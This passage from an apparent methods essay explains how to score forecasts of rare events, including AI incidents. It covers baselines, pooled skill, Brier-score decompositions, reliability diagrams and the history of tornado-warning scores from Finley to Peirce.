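An evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing the baseline before the forecast period begins, along with the source of the past data, the years they cover and the formula, including the weights in any mix. The formula should produce a number above zero even when the past contains no incidents, since the baseline would otherwise match forecaster A. Laplace's rule does this by adding one imaginary incident and one imaginary quiet case, which turns 0 incidents in 1,000 cases into 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. If there are several candidate baselines, the evaluator should choose between them using earlier data, because choosing after the outcomes are known would reintroduce hindsight.

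When no earlier data exist, Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, suggest cross-validation, which keeps the data that define the base rate separate from the data being scored. For example, the baseline for each of ten months could come from the other nine. This still uses later months to "forecast" earlier ones, so it is second-best when the risk is changing.

### Skill that nobody earned

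Even a baseline set in advance can be too easy to beat if it applies a single base rate to cases with very different risks. Hamill and Juras demonstrate this with an imaginary planet of two islands, where no forecaster can do better than state how often each kind of weather occurs on each island. On each island, the daily maximum temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is α on one island and −α on the other, and the event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero.

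For each value of α, Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days. For each day, they drew an observed temperature for each island and, independently, 100 forecast temperatures from the same distribution. The forecast probability was the share of those 100 temperatures that exceeded zero. The forecasts contained no information about any particular day, so their skill should have been zero. Yet when they scored the two islands together, the reported skill rose as α increased.

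All of the apparent skill comes from knowing which island is warmer. When α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. The baseline forecasts the pooled base rate of 50% and scores 0.25. Forecasts close to 84% and 16% score about 0.135, which gives a Brier skill score of about 0.46. When α is 2, the shares are 98% and 2%, and the skill score rises to about 0.91.

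Hamill and Juras found the same effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in the United States for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures yes-or-no forecasts and adjusts for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they put all locations in one table. It was about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

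Collections of questions about AI are likely to mix base rates in this way. Suppose 500 questions are about whether a system will cause a serious injury, with a base rate of 1%, and another 500 are about whether users will get a system to break one of its content rules, with a base rate of 21%. A forecaster answers 1% to every question in the first group and 21% to every one in the second.

| | Injury questions | Content-rule questions | All 1,000 |
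|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 5 | 105 | 110 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.1659 | 0.0879 |
| Score for always saying 11% | 0.0199 | 0.1759 | 0.0979 |
| Skill score against 11% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Skill score against the group's own base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The forecaster's pooled skill score of 0.10 is twice what C got by picking out risky systems. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.76, where 0.5 indicates no discrimination. This area is the chance that a random case with the event received a higher forecast than a random case without it, with ties counted as half. But the forecaster gave every system within a group the same number, so its forecasts could not help anyone choose which system in that group to inspect.

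Pooling also hides real skill. If a second forecaster gave the same answers to the content-rule questions but had a warning sign for injuries as good as C's, the pooled skill score would rise from 0.102 to 0.105, and both round to 0.10.

The conflict forecasts show how knowledge of places can look like foresight. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* reports that its models were better at predicting where people would be killed than when. Knowing which regions are violent counts as skill if the baseline is a forecast of zero everywhere. Much of that advantage disappears when the baseline is instead the recent history of each square and its neighbours, which lowers the 2019 skill score from 0.12 to 0.05.

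In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras consider the objection that a pooled score is valid because it correctly measures skill relative to a different base rate. They accept that people can calculate skill this way but argue against it, because readers will draw false conclusions and find it harder to see which of two models is better.

The objection is stronger when the difference between groups was hard to foresee. If an evaluator gave C's flagged and unflagged systems separate baselines, C's skill score would drop to zero. That would be unfair if C had discovered the warning sign, but fair if every forecaster had received a list of flagged systems with their past incident rates. The evaluator should therefore define the groups before the forecasts arrive, using only information available to all forecasters.

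### Scoring within groups

The safest remedy is to give each group its own baseline and report a separate skill score for each. If readers want a single number, Hamill and Juras suggest either adding up the baseline errors from all the groups and dividing once, or calculating a skill score for each group and averaging the scores, weighting each by its group's number of cases.

The forecaster who states only the group rates scores zero under both methods, but the expert on injuries scores very differently. Dividing once gives the expert a skill score of 0.003, because the content-rule questions supply 94% of the baseline's error. Averaging the two groups' skill scores gives 0.026, half of the 0.052 that the expert earned on injuries. But averaging brings back the unstable ratios. With only five expected injuries, one more or fewer could change the result considerably, and Hamill and Juras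 concede that such averages may be sensitive to outliers.

Another of their simulations shows how strongly common events can dominate a combined score. The forecasts for one island had no skill, while those for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather. When the event was about equally rare on both islands (2.3% and 2.9% of days), the equitable threat scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the combined score was 0.19, close to the average of the two. Hamill and Juras then made the second island's weather more variable, so the event occurred there on 26% of days. The second island's score rose to 0.53 and the combined score to 0.50, although the forecasts for the first island still had no skill.

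Another option is to change the question so that every group has the same base rate. Weather forecasters can ask whether the temperature will be among the warmest 10% for that place, instead of above a fixed number of degrees. AI forecasters might ask whether a system's monthly rate of rule-breaking will be among the highest 10% in its past record. This removes the false skill, but a safety team usually cares whether a system will injure someone, and an unusually bad month for a very safe system may still be harmless.

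Hamill and Juras recommend checking, before using any of these methods, that the baseline forecasts themselves score zero. The pooled calculation for the 1,000 AI questions fails this check, because a forecaster who submits the two base rates scores 0.10.

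## Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

D's skill score of −0.94 mixes two facts: D's warning sign works, and D's probabilities are far too high. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them, which splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. Despite its name, it is low for a well-calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how far event frequencies differ between groups of cases given different forecasts. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the score for always stating the base rate p, and is the same for all forecasters who face the same cases.

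### Deriving the three terms

Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group k has nₖ cases, all with the forecast fₖ, and the event happens in a share oₖ of them. Every case in the group has the same forecast, so the formula for constant forecasts applies:

Brier score within group k = oₖ(1 − oₖ) + (fₖ − oₖ)².

The score for all n cases is the average of the group scores, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

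Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/n) × the sum of nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ).

The sum containing fₖ − oₖ is the reliability term. The other sum measures how unpredictable the outcomes remain after the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups. It is zero only if every group contains only events or only non-events. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) traces this two-part version to Sanders (1963).

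Murphy's version compares the remaining unpredictability with p(1 − p). The weighted average of the group shares oₖ is the base rate p, which gives two identities:

(1/n) × the sum of nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = p − (1/n) × the sum of nₖoₖ²

(1/n) × the sum of nₖ(oₖ − p)² = (1/n) × the sum of nₖoₖ² − p²

Adding them makes the sums of nₖoₖ² cancel and leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p). The remaining unpredictability is therefore p(1 − p) minus the sum containing oₖ − p, which is the resolution. The full split is

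Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) × the sum of nₖ(oₖ − p)² + p(1 − p).

In the 1,000-case example, D forecast 50% for 60 systems with an incident rate of 10%, and 2% for 940 systems with a rate of 0.43%. The squared gaps between forecast and incident rate add up to 60 × 0.4² = 9.6 for the first group and 940 × 0.0157² = 0.23 for the second, so D's reliability is 9.83/1,000, or 0.0098. Resolution uses the squared gaps between the same two incident rates and the base rate of 1%. These add up to 60 × 0.09² = 0.486 and 940 × 0.0057² = 0.031, so D's resolution is 0.517/1,000, or 0.00052.

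| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| B, always 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | 0 | 0.00052 | 0.0099 | 0.0094 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 0.0098 | 0.00052 | 0.0099 | 0.0192 |

B is calibrated but uninformative. D is informative, but its poor calibration outweighs this in its skill score. When the reference forecast is the base rate of the same cases, the skill score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. D gains 0.05 from sorting the systems, the same as C, and loses 0.99 from poor calibration.

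Yates uses the split to compare two imaginary doctors. The first scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and the second scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Subtracting the uncertainty terms leaves 0.04 for the first doctor and −0.0175 for the second. The first doctor has the better raw score, but only the second did better than they would have by always stating the base rate.

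### What recalibration can repair

Replacing each of D's forecasts with the incident rate in its group, a correction called recalibration, turns D into C. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, proves that Murphy's terms are simply scores or differences between scores:

- Reliability is the forecaster's score minus the recalibrated score. For D, this is 0.0192 − 0.0094 = 0.0098.
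- Resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.0099 − 0.0094 = 0.0005.
- Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.0099.

Recalibrating A changes every 0% to 1%, which produces B. Recalibration leaves B and C unchanged. Siegert's version also works for other scores, including the log score, because an evaluator needs only the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones and the base rate.

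Turning D into C uses hindsight, since the rates of 10% and 0.43% come from the cases being scored. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) warns that fitting the correction on data already used to build the forecasts can make calibration look too good, and recommends using separate data. Suppose 10% and 0.43% are the true risks, and the evaluator estimates them from 1,000 past cases, then uses the estimates to correct D's next 1,000 forecasts. The estimate for flagged systems rests on only 60 cases and will typically be wrong by about four percentage points. On average, the estimation errors add about 0.0001 to the Brier score, nearly a fifth of what D gains over the base rate by sorting the systems.

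Recalibration also can't supply information that the forecaster never used, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out. Suppose that 20 of the 60 flagged systems have a 25% risk and the other 40 have a 2.5% risk. Their average is still 10%, so C remains calibrated, and no correction to C's forecasts could separate the 20 from the 40. A forecaster who could separate them would have an expected score of about 0.0087. That improvement on C is larger than C's lead over B, but Murphy's split doesn't show it, because the calculation uses only the groups that C's forecasts create.

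### Two ways to read the record

The record of D's forecasts and their outcomes fits in a small table.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D said 50% | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| D said 2% | 4 | 936 | 940 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, describe two ways to read such a record. The first is to group the cases by forecast and ask how often the event followed. Reading across D's table, an evaluator finds that incidents followed 10% of the 50% forecasts and 0.43% of the 2% forecasts. Comparing these frequencies with the forecasts tests calibration. Murphy and Winkler call this reading the calibration-refinement factorisation, where refinement refers to how often the forecaster uses each probability.

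The alternative is to group the cases by outcome and compare the forecasts given in each group. The table's columns show that D gave the higher forecast to 60% of the systems that had an incident and to 5.5% of those that did not. This grouping tests discrimination, and Murphy and Winkler call it the likelihood-base rate factorisation.

Changing the labels from 50% and 2% to 10% and 0.43% turns the table into C's. The counts stay the same, so discrimination does too. A change in the base rate can also affect calibration without affecting discrimination. If incidents became ten times rarer and the warning sign worked as well as before, it would still flag 60% of the systems with incidents and 5.5% of the others. But the incident rate among flagged systems would fall from 10% to about 1%, so C's forecasts would become badly calibrated.

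### The gap between events and non-events

Yates's own split of the Brier score shows discrimination as a gap between two averages. Let the gap be the mean forecast for events minus the mean forecast for non-events. The average of a squared difference between two quantities equals the sum of their variances, minus twice their covariance, plus the squared difference between their means. Applied to forecasts and outcomes, this gives

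Brier score = p(1 − p) + (mean forecast − p)² + variance of the forecasts − 2 × gap × p(1 − p).

The last part is twice the covariance, which Yates considers the heart of forecasting skill.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast for the 10 incidents | 0% | 1% | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Mean forecast for the 990 quiet cases | 0% | 1% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 26.2 |
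| Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Plus (mean forecast − p)² | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Plus variance of the forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0130 |
| Minus 2 × gap × p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0052 |
| Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0094 | 0.0192 |

D's gap is five times as wide as C's because D's two forecasts are five times as far apart, but D is no better at telling risky systems from safe ones. Stretching the forecasts multiplies the gap by five and the variance by 25, so the extra variance worsens D's score by more than the wider gap improves it. An evaluator should therefore compare gaps only between forecasters with similar calibration, or recalibrate the forecasts first.

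In real forecasts, calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, reports on two forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near several large American cities. Their forecasts for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it did not. Their forecasts for 1 to 8 hours ahead averaged 66% and 37%, which widened the gap from 14 to 29 points. The short-range forecasts were less well calibrated, averaging 11 points too high, but their better discrimination more than made up for this.

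Confusing the two readings can make good calibration look bad. *EVEREST* (2026), a paper on forecasting solar flares, draws separate calibration curves for 71,625 periods without a flare and 104 periods with one. The calibration error is 0.0097 for the periods without a flare and 0.42 for those with one, and *EVEREST* attributes the erratic flare curve to the small number of flares in each bin. But even with unlimited data, a curve drawn only from events could not test calibration, because the event rate among those cases is always 100%. C is perfectly calibrated, yet its average forecast for the ten incidents was only 6.2%.

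### When the bins decide the result

Unlike Yates's split, Murphy's requires evaluators to group forecasts that give the same probability. This is easy when the forecaster uses only two probabilities. But a statistical model may never give the same probability twice, so evaluators usually sort its forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group.

These bins are too wide for rare events. If the lowest bin includes everything up to and including 10%, both of C's forecasts fall into it. The evaluator then has one group with an average forecast of 1% and an incident rate of 1%, and C appears to have no resolution, like B. Moving the boundary so that 10% belongs to the next bin restores C's full resolution of 0.00052.

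With both of C's forecasts in one bin, Murphy's three terms also add up to 0.0099, although C's Brier score is 0.0094. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms close the gap. The first adds the variance of the forecasts within bins, which is 0.0005 for C. The second subtracts twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins, a 0.0010 reduction for C. Stephenson and colleagues prefer to include both terms in a "generalised resolution", which depends less on the choice of bins. For their 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, the sum of the three traditional terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

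Calibration estimates can be unstable even for common events. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and found that calibration looked very different with nine, ten and eleven bins of equal width. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin does not solve the problem, because several identical forecasts may fall on a bin boundary.

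### When chance counts as resolution

Narrower bins can also inflate resolution through chance. Suppose every system has the same 1% risk, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them scatters forecasts at random just above and below 1%. The evaluator sorts the 1,000 forecasts into 50 bins of 20. With about ten incidents in total, most bins will have none, while a few will have one or two, giving incident rates of 5% or 10%. Murphy's formula counts these differences as resolution.

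In a group of nₖ cases with true risk q, the observed rate has variance q(1 − q)/nₖ. The formula multiplies each squared distance by nₖ, so chance alone contributes about q(1 − q) per group, whatever the group's size. When q is 0.01 and there are 1,000 cases in total, each additional group adds about 0.0099/1,000, or 0.00001, to both resolution and reliability. With 50 bins, the ignorant forecaster's expected resolution is 0.00049, almost as high as C's 0.00052.

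The Brier score doesn't reveal the errors in reliability and resolution, because they almost cancel. In the extreme case, every forecast is different, so each forms its own group with an incident rate of 0% or 100%, and resolution reaches its maximum of 0.0099. Anyone could reach this maximum by adding random digits to the base rate.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose subtracting an estimate of the chance contribution. For every group with at least two cases, the evaluator calculates oₖ(1 − oₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1), adds up the results and divides by n. Call the result the correction. Then

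- corrected reliability = reliability − correction
- corrected resolution = resolution − correction + p(1 − p)/(n − 1)
- corrected uncertainty = p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1).

The adjustments cancel, so the three terms still add up to the same Brier score. The correction for C is 0.000096, nearly all of it from the 60 flagged systems, and it lowers C's resolution from 0.00052 to 0.00043. The ignorant forecaster's expected resolution with 50 bins falls to zero.

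C's corrected reliability is −0.0001, which is impossible for an average of squared distances. Ferro and Fricker recommend a further adjustment for negative values and prove that no version of the split can be completely unbiased. The correction also does not work when every forecast is in its own group, because a single case gives no information about chance variation.

Resolution estimates are still noisy after the bias is removed. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) tested the correction on simulated forecasts with a base rate of 30% and a true resolution of 0.0292. Over 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, the uncorrected resolution was on average 0.0032 too high, and the corrected resolution was 0.0003 too low. But the corrected resolution had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across trials, more than a quarter of the true value. Each trial had about 75 events,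 far more than the ten in the 1,000-case example.

### Letting the forecasts' order choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that the event becomes no less likely as the forecast rises, which lets them avoid choosing bins. They use monotone (or isotonic) regression, fitted with the "pool-adjacent-violators" algorithm. The evaluator lists the distinct forecasts from lowest to highest, with the observed event rate for each. Wherever the rate falls from one forecast to the next, the evaluator merges the two groups and calculates their combined rate, repeating this until the rates never fall.

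Here is an invented record of 1,000 cases from a forecaster who uses five probabilities:

| Forecast | Cases | Incidents | Observed rate | Rate after merging | Likely number of incidents if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.14% | 0 to 2 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.14% | 0 to 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 3 | 1.67% | 1.54% | 0 to 4 |
| 3% | 80 | 1 | 1.25% | 1.54% | 0 to 5 |
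| 10% | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1 to 7 |

The observed rate drops from the 0.1% group to the 0.3% group, so the evaluator merges them into one group with 1 incident in 700 cases. The rate drops again from the 1% group to the 3% group, and merging these gives 4 incidents in 260 cases. The rates now rise from 0.14% to 1.54% to 12.5%, so the evaluator can stop merging.

The merged rates serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's differences. The resulting terms, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, are never negative and add up exactly to the score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) prove in the preprint of the same work, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, that the terms equal Murphy's when observed rates already rise with the forecasts. The results for A, B, C and D therefore stay the same.

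Merging removes most of the false resolution, because random ups and downs rarely form a rising sequence. The ignorant forecaster with 50 groups would have an expected resolution of 0.00003 instead of 0.00049. With 1,000 different forecasts, it would be 0.00006 instead of the 0.0099 under Murphy's formula. Some luck still counts as resolution, since a random sequence usually rises somewhere. Merging would also hide a warning sign that worked backwards, because it would combine all the groups and leave no measured discrimination.

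The Niamey data include a real forecaster much like D. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a 52-member ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Its rain forecasts scored 0.266, worse than both always stating the base rate (0.244) and a simple reference forecast based on past rainfall (0.234). The ensemble had more discrimination than the simple forecast, 0.044 against 0.032, but scored poorly because of its miscalibration of 0.066. After recalibration on the same data, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the simple forecast 0.212.

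### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed event rate against the forecast, with one point for each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Forecasts were too high where points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each point. Resolution is the same average measured from a horizontal line at the base rate.

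B has a single point on the diagonal, at 1% across and 1% up. D has one point at 50% across and 10% up, and another at 2% across and 0.43% up. METviewer's *Reliability Plots*, a guide to software for checking weather forecasts, gives a milder example of forecasts that were too high. The base rate of rain was about 5%, and it rained only about 35% of the time after a forecast of 55%. A histogram below the diagram shows that most forecasts were low, so the points on the right are based on few cases.

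Points can also miss the diagonal by chance, which makes these plots hard to interpret. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Brocker and Smith, 2007) addresses this problem by simulating outcomes, and Dimitriadis and colleagues build on that technique. To draw a *consistency band*, the evaluator assumes every stated probability is right, uses it to draw a random outcome for each case, and recalculates the diagram. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the results at each forecast probability form a band around the diagonal. A curve that leaves the band is hard to explain by chance.

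A *confidence band* instead surrounds the estimated curve. The evaluator simulates outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities, and the band shows which true event rates are compatible with the record. An evaluator needs a consistency band to check whether a forecaster is miscalibrated, and a confidence band to estimate how often incidents follow a 10% forecast.

The last column of the five-forecast table shows a simple version of the consistency band, calculated separately for each group. All five incident counts fall within their ranges, so the record gives no good reason to doubt the forecasts, but it is weak evidence for them. If the true risk behind the 0.1% forecasts were 0.3%, the count would still fall between 0 and 2 about 88% of the time. D's error is much easier to detect. If D's 50% forecasts were right, the chance of six or fewer incidents among 60 systems would be less than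 one in a billion.

Both kinds of band rest on the assumption that cases are independent. If incidents cluster, as they would after a faulty update, the bands will be too narrow, and an evaluator may blame the forecaster for a single piece of bad luck.

### Drawing the diagram for very small probabilities

On ordinary axes from 0% to 100%, points with both a forecast and an event rate below 5% fall within 1/400 of the diagram's area. Four of the five points in the invented record would crowd together in that corner. Logarithmic axes spread them out by giving every tenfold increase the same length, so 0.1% is as far from 1% as 10% is from 100%. If both axes use the same scale, perfectly calibrated forecasts still lie on the diagonal.

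On logarithmic axes, distance from the diagonal represents a ratio. D's 50% was 5 times too high and its 2% was 4.7 times too high, so both points lie almost equally far below the line, and the evaluator can see that D exaggerated the risk of the 60 flagged systems and the other 940 by nearly the same factor. On ordinary axes, the first point misses by 40 percentage points and the second by 1.6. The reliability term is also based on percentage points, so 98% of D's total comes from the 60 flagged systems. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* (Murphy, 1991) discusses exaggeration as a problem for forecasts of rare and severe weather.

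If the forecasts have to be binned, the boundaries should also rise by a constant factor, for example 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. Bins with too little data should then be merged with their neighbours. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) describes a similar procedure for forecasts clustered near zero. The procedure starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them into a few with roughly equal numbers of forecasts, subject to a minimum count and a maximum width of ten percentage points.

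When incidents are rare, a minimum number of expected incidents per bin is a better rule than a minimum number of cases. A calibrated forecaster would expect only 0.9 incidents among the 300 cases with a forecast of 0.3%. If the evaluator merges bins until the forecasts in each add up to at least three expected incidents, a calibrated forecaster's bin has at most about a 5% chance of containing no incidents. The evaluator can apply this rule without looking at the outcomes, so hindsight cannot influence the bin boundaries. In the invented record, the rule reduces five points to two. The lower point has an average forecast of 0.35% and an incident rate of 0.45%, and the upper one has 5.3% and 5.0%.

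Each point belongs at the average forecast in its bin, not at the bin's midpoint. Suppose a bin runs from 1% to 10%, but its average forecast is 2%. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 2% of the cases will end in an incident. Plotting the point at the midpoint of 5.5% would make the forecaster appear to have overstated the risk almost threefold.

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so forecasts of 0%, such as A's, and bins without incidents need a separate strip along the edge of the diagram, with a visible break in the axis. If the evaluator replaced zero with a small number instead, the point's distance from the diagonal would depend on the number chosen. For a bin without incidents, the evaluator can draw a line from the strip up to the highest plausible rate, which is about 1% after no incidents in 300 cases. A histogram with a logarithmic count axis can show 400 forecasts of 0.1%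 and 40 forecasts of 10% together. Printing the number of incidents beside each point shows readers how few it is based on.

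## Scoring yes-or-no warnings and risk rankings

A safety team that trusts a forecaster's probabilities still has to decide which systems to inspect. It can set a threshold, say 10%, and treat every forecast at or above it as a warning. Other forecasters only issue warnings or rank the systems from most to least risky, without giving probabilities, so an evaluator can't draw a reliability diagram for them.

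A record of warnings comes down to four counts. A hit is an event that followed a warning, and a miss is an event without one. A false alarm is a warning with no event, and a correct negative is a quiet case with no warning. If the team treats C's 10% forecasts as warnings, the 1,000 cases contain 6 hits, 4 misses, 54 false alarms and 936 correct negatives. Grouping the cases by outcome, as tests of discrimination do, gives two rates:

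- hit rate H = hits ÷ (hits + misses), which is 6/10 = 0.60 for C
- false alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives), which is 54/990 = 0.055 for C.

Meteorologists have argued since 1884 about how to combine the four counts into one score.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Most forecasts covered a period of eight hours. Finley counted a warning as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly within the district. He had more than 800 reporting stations but thought them too few for the area, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results for March to May:

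| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No warning | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Similarly, C is right about whether to warn in 94.2% of the 1,000 cases, while A, who never expects an incident, is right in 99%.

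The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied two months after Finley's paper appeared. He objected that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts. Gilbert's first alternative leaves out the correct negatives, and weather forecasters now call it the threat score:

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28/123 = 0.23.

Someone who never warns gets 0. But Gilbert saw that the score depends heavily on how common the event is. The same formula gives 2,680/2,775, or 0.97, for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts.

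His second alternative allowed for luck. Finley warned in 100 of the 2,803 cases and tornadoes occurred in 51, so 100 warnings issued at random would have produced about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.22. Weather services still use this version, now called the equitable threat score.

The Heidke score makes the same allowance for all correct forecasts, including the correct negatives. With 100 random warnings, a guesser would expect to be right 2,655.6 times. Finley was right 52.4 times more than that, and a perfect forecaster would have been right 147.4 times more:

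Heidke score = (correct − correct by chance) ÷ (all forecasts − correct by chance) = 52.4/147.4 = 0.36.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce took a different route in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and raises no false alarms. If the guesser warns in a share r of cases, the combined rates are

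H = i + (1 − i)r and F = (1 − i)r.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves i, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

Peirce score = H − F = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

Finley's record is therefore what we would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone who warned at random 5.5% of the time had made the rest.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another measure a month later. It multiplies the Peirce score by a second difference, which is the share of warnings that a tornado followed (28%) minus the share of all-clear forecasts that a tornado followed (0.9%). The product for Finley is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.14. A flaw in Doolittle's measure is that a forecaster who is wrong every time gets a perfect 1, because both differences are then −1.

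| Score | Finley | Never warning of tornadoes | C, warning at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Threat | 0.23 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio | 45 | undefined | 26 |

The odds ratio in the last row is (hits × correct negatives) ÷ (misses × false alarms). It divides the odds of a tornado after a warning (28 to 72) by the odds after an all-clear (23 to 2,680), which gives about 45. People easily misread this number. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research group, interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a warning would be a hit, but 72 of Finley's 100 warnings were false alarms.

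C does slightly better than Finley on the Peirce score but less than half as well on the Heidke and threat scores, so which one ranks higher depends on the score used.

### The case for the Peirce score

In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) set three requirements for scoring warnings of rare and severe events and argue that only the Peirce score meets all three.

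First, a score should give credit only for doing better than chance. The percentage correct fails this test. So does the threat score, because a guesser's result varies with the base rate. If an event happens in half of all cases, someone who warns at random half the time gets a threat score of 0.33, higher than Finley's 0.23. The F1 score (2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)), which is popular in machine learning, has the same weakness.

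The next requirement is that a score have the right direction of fit, an idea Ebert and Milne take from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Forecasts, like the detective's list, should match what happens, so a score should take the events as fixed and measure how well the warnings match them. The Peirce score does this. Precision, the share of warnings that come true, takes the warnings as fixed instead, and Doolittle's measure, the threat score and F1 mix the two approaches.

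Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent because it compares Finley with a perfect forecaster, who would have issued 51 warnings, but uses Finley's 100 warnings to calculate how many forecasts that forecaster would get right by chance. Using 51 warnings instead reduces the perfect forecaster's lead over chance from 147.4 correct forecasts to 100.1. Finley's lead of 52.4 is 0.52 of that, which equals the Peirce score.

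Finally, a miss should count for more than a false alarm when the event is severe. The Peirce score can be written as

1 − misses ÷ events − false alarms ÷ non-events.

Each miss lowered Finley's score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowered it by 1/2,752, so one miss counted as much as 54 false alarms. In the 1,000-case example, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms.

Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first, with 5 false alarms and 1 miss, gets a Peirce score of 0.82. The second, with 1 false alarm and 5 misses, gets 0.50. Both get a Heidke score of 0.62. The comparison is a little unfair to the Heidke score, because the first forecaster faced 6 events and the second faced 10. Ebert and Milne also prove that when the number of events is fixed and small, an extra miss lowers the Heidke score more than an extra false alarm does.

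The argument from direction of fit is convincing as long as the aim is to rate the forecaster. But a safety team that has just received a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right, and only precision measures that. Ebert and Milne treat a forecast's value to its users as separate from its quality, and would not use precision even to break a tie between equally skilful forecasters.

The Peirce score requires a count of quiet cases. The public databases of AI incidents do not have this count, and forecasters of AI incidents often lack it too. Ebert and Milne cite Ian Jolliffe's defence of F1 as useful when the correct negatives are unknown or hard to define. They reply that without this count nobody can tell whether the warnings beat chance, and that forecasters of natural hazards usually have it.

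### A score that favours many warnings

The Peirce score penalizes misses so heavily that it rewards frequent warnings. Suppose a case has probability q of ending in an incident. Warning about it raises the expected Peirce score by q divided by the number of events and lowers it by (1 − q) divided by the number of non-events. The gain is larger than the loss whenever q is above the base rate. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by warning about every case with above-average risk, even if that risk is only 1.1%.

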